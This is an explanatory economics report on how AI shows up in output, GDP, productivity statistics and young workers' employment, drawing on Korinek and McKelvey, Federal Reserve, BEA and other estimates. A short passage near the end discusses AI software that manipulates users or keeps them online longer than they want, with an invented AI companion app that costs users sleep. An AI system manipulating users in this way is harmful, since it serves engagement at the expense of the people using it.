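Estimated spending on computing, measured by what it would have cost to rent rather than what companies paid, grew about 2.4 times a year, while computing power grew about 3.1 times. Korinek and McKelvey kept the rent for each type of chip constant and used the lowest contract rate they could find. As a check, they also estimated spending from worldwide chip sales. That estimate grew faster, but the two broadly agreed after an adjustment for geography.

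Spending by some leading developers is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its computing costs are quadrupling every year.

### Thirty-nine times as much output

Companies use AI computing either to run finished models for users or to develop new ones. Hardly any data exist on the split between these uses, so Korinek and McKelvey assume it is equal, based on anecdotal accounts.

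For the half that runs models, they need a price index. They sort models into tiers by benchmark performance and follow the price of the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. On average, the price of a token at a given level of performance fell by 97 per cent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models also give longer answers than they used to. Responses to benchmark questions grew about 2.2 times longer each year, so the number of answers a dollar could buy rose more slowly:

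35 ÷ 2.2 = 16

The price of an answer therefore fell to a sixteenth of its earlier level, or by 94 per cent. Spending grew by about 144 per cent a year, which is a factor of 2.44:

2.44 × 16 = 39

Real output from running models thus grew 39-fold a year. Output from the other half, developing models, grew 8.8-fold a year, as computing power roughly tripled and what developers could achieve with a given amount of it nearly tripled.

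The paper's total, about 24 times a year, is the simple average of 39 and 8.8. A weighted average would give 33 times if running models took up 80 per cent of spending, and 15 times if it took up 20 per cent. The choice of averaging formula also matters when growth rates are so far apart. A Fisher index, which Korinek and McKelvey use for AI GDP, would give about 18.5 times if spending were split equally in both years.

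### Response length and benchmark tiers

In the table below, spending always grows by a factor of 2.44 a year, and only the price series changes. The growth figures are illustrative because the studies cover different periods and only some account for longer answers.

| Price series | Annual fall in price | Implied annual growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey, ignoring response length | 97% | 85 times |
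| Korinek and McKelvey, responses 2.2 times longer | 94% | 39 times |
| Korinek and McKelvey, if responses grew 4.4 times longer | 87% | 19 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest tier | 97% | 76 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all tiers together | 80% to 90% | 12 to 24 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest tier | 41% | 4 times |
| Zhu, hedonic index per token | 40% | 4 times |
| Zhu, matched-model index per token | 7% | 2.6 times |

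In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the full cost of running a benchmark, so their figures include the cost of longer answers. On a test of science questions, prices fell by a factor of about 31 a year for the most capable tier of models but only 1.7 for the least capable. Epoch AI found an even wider spread in how fast the price per token fell, from 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and performance level. An average across tiers therefore depends heavily on which tiers it includes and how they are weighted.

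If Zhu's hedonic index were adjusted for the same 2.2-fold growth in response length, the 40 per cent fall would become a rise of about 32 per cent. Zhu also estimated the price of a completed task directly and could not establish a decline. This is weak evidence against a fall, because Zhu had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the price has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Their study mostly covers models missing from Zhu's task-based series.

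Some of the gap between 94 and 40 per cent may reflect a real slowdown, since Zhu's period is more recent. Korinek and McKelvey's decision to follow the cheapest model in each tier also matters. Their price data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which found that open-source models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar scores but consistently attracted less than 30 per cent of use. Many buyers evidently see differences that the scores do not capture, so the cheapest price is a poor guide to what they pay for the quality they want.

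Korinek and McKelvey's own figures give another reason to doubt that output grew 39-fold in a year. Computing power grew 3.1-fold, so each unit of it would have had to produce more than 12 times as much as the year before. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, better algorithms make models only about three times as efficient to run each year, which would imply that output grew about ninefold. Korinek and McKelvey also assume that AI companies' profit margins did not change much, though they acknowledge that they know little about them. If competition reduced those margins, prices fell faster than output grew.

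### An AI GDP of $250 billion

To measure AI as a single sector, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all of it takes place on an island that imports its electricity and human labour. The island's GDP, which they call AI GDP, is the value of its products minus the cost of those imports.

| Component in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing used to develop models | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
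| Data-centre staff | −0.4 |
| Staff who build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

AI GDP subtracts employees' pay, which statisticians would include in the value added of the US AI industry. Korinek and McKelvey also estimated the $164.4 billion for AI services rather than using recorded sales. They multiplied the cost of the computing used to run models by 1.5 to allow for a profit margin and other value added. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide sales of AI software and services in 2025 at $72 billion. Definitions differ, but much of the larger figure is probably AI that companies gave away or used themselves. Including free use helps measure AI activity, but it also departs from the standard accounts.

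In real terms, AI GDP grew by about 2,600 per cent in 2024 and again in 2025. At 2023 prices, the 2025 total was $31.2 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure is a poor measure of the AI's value.

### Why GDP barely moves

GDP counts final products, and most of the AI that businesses buy is an intermediate input, which they use up in making something else. Suppose an insurer spends $10,000 a year on AI and sells $1 million of insurance to households. The next year it spends the same amount on AI, but the price of AI has fallen to a sixteenth of what it was. For simplicity, assume the AI company buys no inputs of its own.

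| At first-year prices | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's value added | $10,000 | $160,000 |
| Insurer's output | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI used by the insurer | $10,000 | $160,000 |
| Insurer's value added | $990,000 | $840,000 |
| GDP | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The better deflator makes the AI company look 16 times as productive and the insurer less productive, because the insurer seems to need far more AI to produce the same insurance. The choice of deflator does not affect GDP, which rises by 2 per cent either way if AI helps the insurer sell 2 per cent more insurance at the same price.

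The AI deflator does affect GDP when AI is a final product, such as a household's chatbot subscription, a sale to a foreign customer or a model that a company develops for its own long-term use. (Data-centre construction enters GDP separately, as investment.) Bontadini and colleagues argue that more AI spending should be counted as final. A business may pay monthly for AI services that it uses to build a customised model, and that model can last for years even though the accounts treat the fees as a running cost.

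Korinek and McKelvey estimate that their quality adjustment could add at most 2 percentage points to US real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Reaching those limits would require every improvement in the AI that businesses buy to pass directly into final products. They do not claim that errors in measuring AI already have much effect on the headline figures.

They expect this to change if AI begins to replace workers on a large scale. Better computer chips raised output only as fast as people found uses for them, but an AI system that can do a whole job does not have that limit. Buyers might then compare the price of AI with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI, and the price might stop falling so fast. This possibility is a reason to start collecting better data, though it doesn't show that a boom is already missing from GDP.

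### Whether higher scores mean more value

Suppose a law firm pays $1 for each AI summary of a document and orders ten a week. When the price falls to about 6 cents, it orders 390 a week. Its spending is now 2.44 times as high, and the real output of summaries is correctly measured as 39 times as high. But the firm did not buy the other 380 at $1, so each must be worth less than that to it. If the first ten are worth $1.50 each and the rest 10 cents each, the total value rises from $15 to $53, or to about 3.5 times as much.

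The economist Timothy Taylor writes on the blog Conversable Economist that a hedonic adjustment captures improvements in what companies produce but does not directly account for how much buyers value them. Extra speed and power may be very useful up to a point and then matter less. The official price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. Taylor explains that a computer with 2005 features would have cost about that much less in 2018, not that shoppers paid that much less for the computers they bought. Few people in 2018 would have wanted a machine with 2005 features.

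Buyers' behaviour suggests that better models have some value. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best performance of 2023 fell about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available. People who wanted translation or role-play often chose much weaker ones, apparently because the extra capability was not worth the price to them.

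Price indexes can also understate the gains from AI, because some tasks it performs were impossible at any price a year earlier. Korinek and McKelvey add a new performance tier to their index only in the month after it appears, which leaves out the benefit of its arrival. They cite the earlier example of mobile phone service, which the official US price index for telecommunications ignored at first, overstating inflation in that category by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

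The benchmarks are another weak point. Zhu found that scores on six of them showed a pattern consistent with contamination, meaning models may have seen the test questions during training. A hedonic index depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on which is better. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it greatly reduced the estimated fall in prices under two of Zhu's three statistical methods.

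Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people may use a more powerful model than a job needs or use AI for tasks that bring little benefit. They still consider the growth extraordinary even if their adjustment is somewhat too large. That seems right for the amount of AI produced, since computing power alone tripled each year, but the benefits may not have grown nearly as fast.

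### How the Bureau of Economic Analysis approaches AI prices

BEA has no price index for AI. Its researchers have instead studied the prices charged by industries that use a lot of AI. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares the quarter of industries that use AI most with the rest. After adjusting for earlier differences between industries, it finds that the heavy users' prices rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in 2022 and 2023.

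With this approach, researchers need no benchmark scores and can look for AI's effects in the products that customers buy. But they cannot separate AI from everything else that affected prices in those two years. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022, and in autumn 2023 just 3.9 per cent of US businesses used AI to produce goods or services, according to survey figures in New Space Economy. An effect of 2 points a year across whole industries therefore seems too large to attribute to AI. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference, and they call for data on what each industry spends on AI and for price indexes that hold AI's quality constant.

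BEA researchers have also considered a satellite account for AI, like the one for unpaid household work. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that such accounts bring together activities that the standard statistics spread across several industries. Compilers would identify the products that involve AI, such as chips, software and cloud services, and estimate what share of each is AI. They could then use these shares to calculate AI's output, value added, jobs and pay.

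Korinek and McKelvey offer their estimates as building blocks for such an account, but they start from computing power, while BEA would start from products. The two approaches could therefore give very different totals for a free chatbot, which uses a lot of computing power but has no sales. BEA would also have to separate AI from other uses of the same products. Trade statistics, for example, group AI chips with other chips, and companies' financial reports often do not show how much of their revenue comes from AI or from production in the United States.

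## AI in United States GDP and productivity statistics

Falling AI prices hardly affect US GDP, because most of the AI that businesses buy is an input to something else. Data centres affect GDP directly, because the whole cost of building them and filling them with servers counts as investment. But most of the servers come from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports from GDP. AI can seem responsible for nearly all of the country's growth in early 2025 before this subtraction, but its share is much smaller afterwards.

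### How a data centre enters GDP

One way to calculate GDP is to add up consumption (C), investment (I), government spending (G) and exports (X), then subtract imports (M):

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

The spending figures include foreign goods, so subtracting imports leaves what the country itself produced.

Suppose a company builds a data centre on the island, whose GDP is otherwise 800,000 crowns. It spends 28,000 crowns on imported servers and 12,000 on local builders who had no other work.

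| | Crowns | Contribution to growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +40,000 | +5.0 |
| Imports | −28,000 | −3.5 |
| GDP | +12,000 | +1.5 |

The gross contribution is 5 points and the net contribution is 1.5. Like the farm's harvester, the servers leave GDP unchanged, because they are added as investment and subtracted as imports. News reports often describe only the subtraction. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) ("AI equipment imports lowered US GDP growth in the third quarter") gives analysts' estimate that these imports took about 1.5 points off growth. But without the imports, there would have been no investment in that equipment either.

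Contributions to growth depend on changes in spending. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, the second one adds nothing to growth, although it takes as much work to build. If the company builds none, GDP falls by about 1.5 per cent.

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, calculate how much investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers contributes to US GDP growth (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). They multiply each category's share of GDP by its annualised growth. If computers make up 1 per cent of GDP and investment in them grows by 10 per cent in a quarter, they contribute about 0.4 points to annualised GDP growth (0.01 × 4 × 10). The economists add up the contributions, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. They count only part of that trade because some imported computers are laptops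 for households.

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so every estimate of AI's contribution to GDP based on them includes items that have little to do with AI, such as payroll software and power lines to factories. One such estimate also leaves out the networking equipment in data centres, because the official category for that equipment includes mobile phones.

Timing can also distort the net figure. Imported servers waiting for installation should count as inventories, which offset the import. An estimate that compares only computer investment with computer imports leaves out these inventories, so it is too low for the quarter when the servers arrive. This could affect estimates for the third quarter of 2026, when, according to Kommersant, companies were buying equipment ahead of a 15 per cent tariff on polysilicon products due on 4 December.

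### Gross and net estimates

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that US investment in computers grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025. Imports of computers and parts grew at rates of 236, 47 and 24 per cent. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, but factories in Asia make most of the chips, and much of the server assembly takes place in countries such as Mexico.

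The best-known gross estimate comes from Rubinton and Patro (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Their *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* added up four categories: information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centres. A briefing by PeerLabs (2026) puts the combined quarterly contributions at between 0.48 and 1.30 percentage points. Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* reports the estimate as 39 per cent of growth in the third quarter of 2025, but that share probably describes the first nine months as a whole, the period that Rubinton and Patro studied. Growth averaged 2.5 per cent over those months, and 39 per cent of that is about 1 point. GDP grew at a rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, so 39 per cent would be 1.7 points, above the PeerLabs range.

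Shares of growth can also be misleading when growth is low. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025. GDP shrank at a rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 per cent in the second, an average of 1.6 per cent, so a contribution of 1.5 points made up nearly all of it. In the third quarter, the same 1.5 points would have been about a third of growth.

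Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy estimate that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, but almost 0.3 points after subtracting imports. The net contribution was 0.6 and 0.2 points in the next two quarters. They put the net contribution at around 20 per cent of growth over the nine months, although their rounded figures give closer to 15. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same three quarters. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, told an interviewer that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

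The net figures could be too low. The price of an imported server includes the American designer's profit on the chip. If the accounts subtract the full price but don't record all of that profit as an export of services, they subtract some American output along with the foreign output. Carpinelli and colleagues raise this possibility without estimating its size. They also totaled the value added of technology industries, which includes the services those industries already sell as well as new investment. The total was 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, though much of the activity in those industries is unrelated to AI.

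In the first quarter of 2026, GDP grew at a rate of 2.1 per cent. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists put AI's net contribution at 0.73 percentage points, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. The gross contribution was therefore about 1.2 points, more than half of growth, and the net contribution was about a third. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, similarly found that technology investment, before subtracting imports, made up 50.2 per cent of growth in the year to the second quarter.

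US economic growth reached 4.3 per cent in the third quarter. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first official estimate, investment in computers grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent and investment in software at 9.6 per cent. But *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn on Econbrowser, shows that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as computer and software investment added. The investment figure excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs mostly domestic labour, so the net contribution was probably positive.

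| Estimate | Period | Before imports (points) | After imports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.48 to 1.30 | – |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | Above 1 | Almost 0.3 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Second and third quarters of 2025 | – | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| MRB Partners, cited by PeerLabs | 2025 | About 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, cited by Gizmodo | 2025 | – | About 0 |
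| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | About 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Same size as imports | About 0 |

### GDP without the boom

None of these figures measures how much smaller the economy would be without AI. Unlike the island's builders, who had no other work, an American electrician who wires a data centre might otherwise have wired houses.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate an economy without the boom. By this estimate, data centre construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by November 2026. The accompanying rise in share prices had a larger effect, since people spend more when their shares are worth more. Together they had raised GDP by 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small partly because the economy was already near full employment,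 so extra demand raises interest rates, which discourages other investment, especially in housing. Home building did shrink at a rate of 3.3 per cent in the third quarter, although high interest rates have other causes too.

Furman warns that this is just one model. The simulation also leaves out the output of the new data centres and any effect of AI on productivity.

Renting out AI chips could soon add as much to GDP as the investment in them did. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building. Cloud companies quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, and running it costs around $0.2 million. A fully rented rack would therefore pay for itself within a year.

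This conclusion depends on how computing is split between final uses, such as developing a new model, and intermediate ones, such as processing an insurer's claims. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share is final, but they know of no data on the split. Large customers also negotiate their own contracts, so the quoted rents may be too high.

GDP does not deduct the cost of equipment wearing out, which matters more for servers than for most buildings. Servers make up about two-thirds of the rack's cost. If they last four years, $750,000 of what the rack adds to GDP each year only covers the cost of replacing them.

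### Productivity growth since 2019

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6 per cent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile. Over the whole year, productivity grew by 2.4 per cent, revised from 2.1 per cent in BLS's earlier release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

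The nonfarm business sector excludes government and non-profit organisations that serve households. The problem of valuing public services at cost therefore hardly affects these figures, but they also exclude any effect AI has on state schools or non-profit nursing homes.

Productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since the current business cycle began in late 2019, compared with 1 to 1.5 per cent for most of the period since the early 2000s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the figure at 2.0 per cent until March 2026, when it lowered its estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left its estimate of output unchanged.

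Furman estimates that AI has added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019, according to Yicai's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). That would be about one-thirtieth of the roughly 14 per cent growth in productivity over that time. The correction to hours worked had a larger effect, at 0.2 points a year for six years, or about 1.2 points in total. Furman expects AI to help raise annual growth from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

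In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They think the recent improvement mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, but they expect large effects later. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, when few businesses were using AI.

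If AI were causing productivity to accelerate, the acceleration should be greatest in the industries where AI can help with the most work. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the difference is not new. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, although it found gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

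Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, doubts that the productivity figures show any AI effect. Labour productivity can rise because workers have more equipment, even if total factor productivity (TFP) does not. Mihov told Yicai that TFP did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025, and that it fell in early 2026. In *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, the investment firm GSFM points to a slowdown in another TFP series, which the San Francisco Fed adjusts for how intensively businesses use their workers and machines. Both assessments predate the strong third-quarter figure. A data-centre boom can also temporarily lower measured TFP, because the servers count as capital before companies have found good uses for them.

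Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the surveys on what chatbots are worth, is more optimistic. Richmond Fed researchers quote him as saying that AI is creating "the potential to have massive productivity gains". Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that he has a $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon, a sceptic, on how fast US productivity will grow this decade. Growth so far favours the optimists, but winning the bet would not show that AI caused the growth.

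The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, has published industry-level results from its own researchers in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). In their main model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. It is also associated with a shift towards younger, less educated workers. The evidence became weaker when Highfill and Samuels changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread. This is a serious weakness with such recent data, because an analyst who dates AI's spread to 2021 rather than 2024 could credit it with an industry's recovery from the pandemic.

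Mistakes in the output figures could hide a real effect of AI. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they leave the improvement in the software out of real output.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed in 2021 that a major new technology can at first make a country look less productive than it is. To benefit from the technology, businesses have to retrain staff and redesign how they work. This is an investment, because its benefits come later, but the national accounts record most of it only as a cost. Measured productivity therefore falls and then rises in a J-shaped curve.

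In a simplified form that works when the unrecorded amounts are small:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − a + b

Here a is the increase in unrecorded investment and b is the extra output that earlier unrecorded investment makes possible, both as a share of total output.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each produce £100,000 worth of insurance a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the claims process around AI. In the second year they return to their old jobs, and the new process raises the company's output by 3 per cent. Hours and equipment stay the same in both years.

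| | Before | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance produced | £10.0m | £9.0m | £10.3m |
| Unrecorded investment, at cost | £0 | £1.0m | £0 |
| Total output | £10.0m | £10.0m | £10.3m |
| Growth in measured productivity | – | −10% | +14% |
| Growth in total output per hour | – | 0% | +3% |

In the first year, a is 10 per cent and b is zero, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent although the staff produce as much as before. In the second year, a is −10 per cent because the redesign is over, and b is 3 per cent. The formula gives a rise of 13 per cent, but the official figure would be 14 per cent because it is calculated from the lower recorded total of £9 million.

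True TFP does not change in either year. The extra £300,000 is the return on the redesign, just as a new machine would earn a return. Official figures would therefore understate the insurer's TFP growth in the first year and overstate it in the second.

Unrecorded investment distorts measured growth only when the amount of that investment changes, much as only changes in consumer surplus mattered in Syverson's test. If the insurer kept ten people on redesign work every year, its measured output would always be too low, but its measured growth rate after the first year would be roughly right.

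### A J-curve or a weak effect

The insurer's first-year figures would have been the same if the redesign had failed. Measured productivity would still have risen by 11 per cent in the second year, when the ten employees went back to selling insurance and output returned to £10 million. A dip followed by a rebound therefore doesn't show that AI worked unless productivity rises above its starting level, and by more than in similar companies that did not reorganise.

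Testing this would require several years of data on output and on the hours staff spend on training and redesign. Economists have also tried to infer the value of unrecorded investment from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for a company's know-how as well as its buildings and machines. That evidence is hard to use during a stock-market boom, because high prices may also reflect excessive optimism.

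Furman described three kinds of company to Yicai. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, which is the downward part of the J-curve. Most have not really begun to use it. Perhaps 10 per cent have found out how to use it and become much more productive. If the first group later catches up with the third, the J-curve explanation will look right. But the third group may have been unusually well managed, or may do work that suits AI better.

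For *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at US companies and found that AI use was already widespread but shallow. Measured gains were smaller than those executives perceived. A J-curve could produce this gap, but so could wishful thinking, and doctors and programmers have also overestimated how much AI helped them. The J-curve does not easily explain the present if use is shallow, because a company that has barely started using AI is unlikely to be spending much of its staff's time on reorganisation. Shallow use fits better with the simpler explanation that most of AI's effect has yet to begin.

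Bottlenecks could also keep the effect small. Soto and colleagues point out that experiments usually measure single tasks, and a programmer who writes code 10 per cent faster may not raise a company's output if the delay lies elsewhere. In that case, productivity will not rise later unless the company removes the bottleneck. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries highly exposed to AI and the rest. A gap clearly larger than the one before generative AI would be evidence against a weak effect.

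### Hulten's formula

Many economists forecast AI's effect on TFP using a result from Charles Hulten:

TFP gain = share of the economy affected × cost saving

Suppose a country spends 5 per cent of its GDP on bookkeeping, and AI lets businesses keep the same books for 20 per cent less. This frees workers and equipment worth 1 per cent of GDP (0.05 × 0.20). If they move to equally valuable work, the country can produce 1 per cent more with the same resources. If the bookkeepers instead use the saved time to rest at their desks, like many of the Korean office workers, the gain does not appear in output.

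Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 per cent of the economy, and businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those, which gives an affected share of 4.6 per cent. AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs on these tasks, and labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the value added, so the overall cost saving is 14.4 per cent:

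0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 per cent works out to less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got 6.8 per cent, about ten times as much. The last column of the table starts from Acemoglu's estimate and replaces his inputs with theirs one at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
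|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Exposure explains almost half of the gap in proportional terms, and the share of profitable tasks explains another third. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how widely businesses will use AI, and much less about how much it saves when they do.

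Acemoglu's 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, such as software that inspects products on a production line, so it was only a rough guide to chatbots even in 2024. AI has since become much cheaper for a given level of ability and can complete much longer tasks, so both of Acemoglu's estimates of AI's reach now look low. Aghion and Bunel's total may still be wrong, because AI that could do a task profitably has no effect until a business reorganises to use it.

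Suh and colleagues used the South Korean survey to estimate that AI had contributed at most 1.0 per cent to Korean output by mid-2025. In a rough comparison, that ceiling is already above Acemoglu's ten-year forecast for the United States, but it assumes that workers used all their saved time productively.

More recently, Anton Korinek and four co-authors set out three scenarios for the years to 2030. The MIT Stone Center lists their cumulative TFP gains as 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 per cent. The lowest gain is close to Acemoglu's figure but takes six years instead of ten. In the highest scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and businesses use it in 60 per cent of cases.

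Hulten's formula is exact only for small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further savings on that task matter less. Multiplying the inputs of Korinek's highest scenario gives 14.4 per cent, one percentage point more than the full model gives. The formula also leaves out new products and anything outside GDP, such as the time a family saves on its tax return.

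### Tasks with no clear measure of success

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 per cent may be too high. The 27 per cent saving is the average from two experiments, one on customer support and one on writing, in which it was fairly easy to tell good work from bad. Acemoglu calls such tasks easy to learn. Other tasks, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough or deciding how to comfort a frightened care-home resident, depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. An AI model can be trained on what people do in these cases, but without a reliable record of which responses worked best, it may not do much better than the average person.

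Suppose such tasks make up a quarter of the total and AI brings only a quarter of the usual saving on them. The forecast falls to 0.54 per cent:

0.66 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.54

Acemoglu's adjusted forecast is about 0.53 per cent. The direction of the adjustment fits Epoch AI's finding that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. The size of the adjustment is much less certain, because nobody has good data on savings in work that is hard to judge.

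Official statistics are also weakest for these tasks, so a low forecast for measured TFP could be correct even if AI made residents' care much kinder or much colder.

### Products that raise GDP and lower welfare

Acemoglu also considers products that people would be better off without, such as software that manipulates its users or keeps them online longer than they want. GDP counts spending on these products like any other spending. If the products are free, GDP counts the advertising that funds them as part of the price of whatever the advertisers sell.

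Suppose a company on the island hires programmers who had no other work and pays them 8,000 crowns a year to run an AI companion app. A hundred islanders each pay 80 crowns a year for it out of their savings. They join because their friends have joined, as many students did with TikTok, and using the app makes each of them lose sleep worth 20 crowns.

| | Crowns a year |
|---|---|
| Change in GDP | +8,000 |
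| Programmers' income | +8,000 |
| Users' fees | −8,000 |
| Users' lost sleep | −2,000 |
| Net effect on the islanders | −2,000 |

GDP rises by 1 per cent, but the islanders as a group are worse off. A better deflator would not reveal the loss, because the company provides the service that its users pay for. Statisticians would need to know how much users would pay to have the app disappear for everyone, as in the study of TikTok and Instagram.

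## Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

AI has had little effect on overall US productivity so far, but it could still have greatly affected particular groups of workers. Economists have paid most attention to people in their early twenties, because AI can do much of the routine work that employers used to give to new recruits. In one large set of American payrolls, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI and risen in other jobs. The pattern is much weaker in national surveys, and it is unclear how much of the pattern AI caused.

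### Measuring exposure

To estimate a job's exposure, or how much of its work AI could do or assist with, researchers usually start from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. In widely used ratings published by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, a task counts in full if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software. An occupation with ten tasks scores 0.5 if four of them meet the standard with a chatbot alone and two more would need the software.

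Either people or AI models can rate how exposed tasks are to AI. Dominski and Lee (2025) had newer models rate the tasks, so that the scores change as AI improves, and compared the scores with changes in employment and hours.

These ratings describe what AI could do, not what people use it for. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. It separates automation, in which the user hands over a task, from augmentation, in which the user works on it with the AI. But it covers only one company's customers. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines ratings with records of use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of workers about their use of AI.

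A high exposure score does not mean that jobs will disappear. If AI makes accountants cheaper to employ, their clients may buy enough extra accounting to keep them all busy.

### Headcount, hours, pay, vacancies and unemployment

Suppose ten people leave an insurer every year and it normally hires ten graduates to replace them. This year it hires six. Headcount falls by four, although the insurer dismissed nobody. Total hours fall by less if the remaining staff work longer. Average pay may rise, because the four graduates it did not hire would have been among the lowest paid.

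Unemployment rises only if the four graduates look for work and find none. If one stays at university and the other three take jobs in shops, unemployment doesn't change. Vacancies could even go up, since AI makes job advertisements easier to write and employers may post some they have little intention of filling. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects in the United States may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

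### The payroll study

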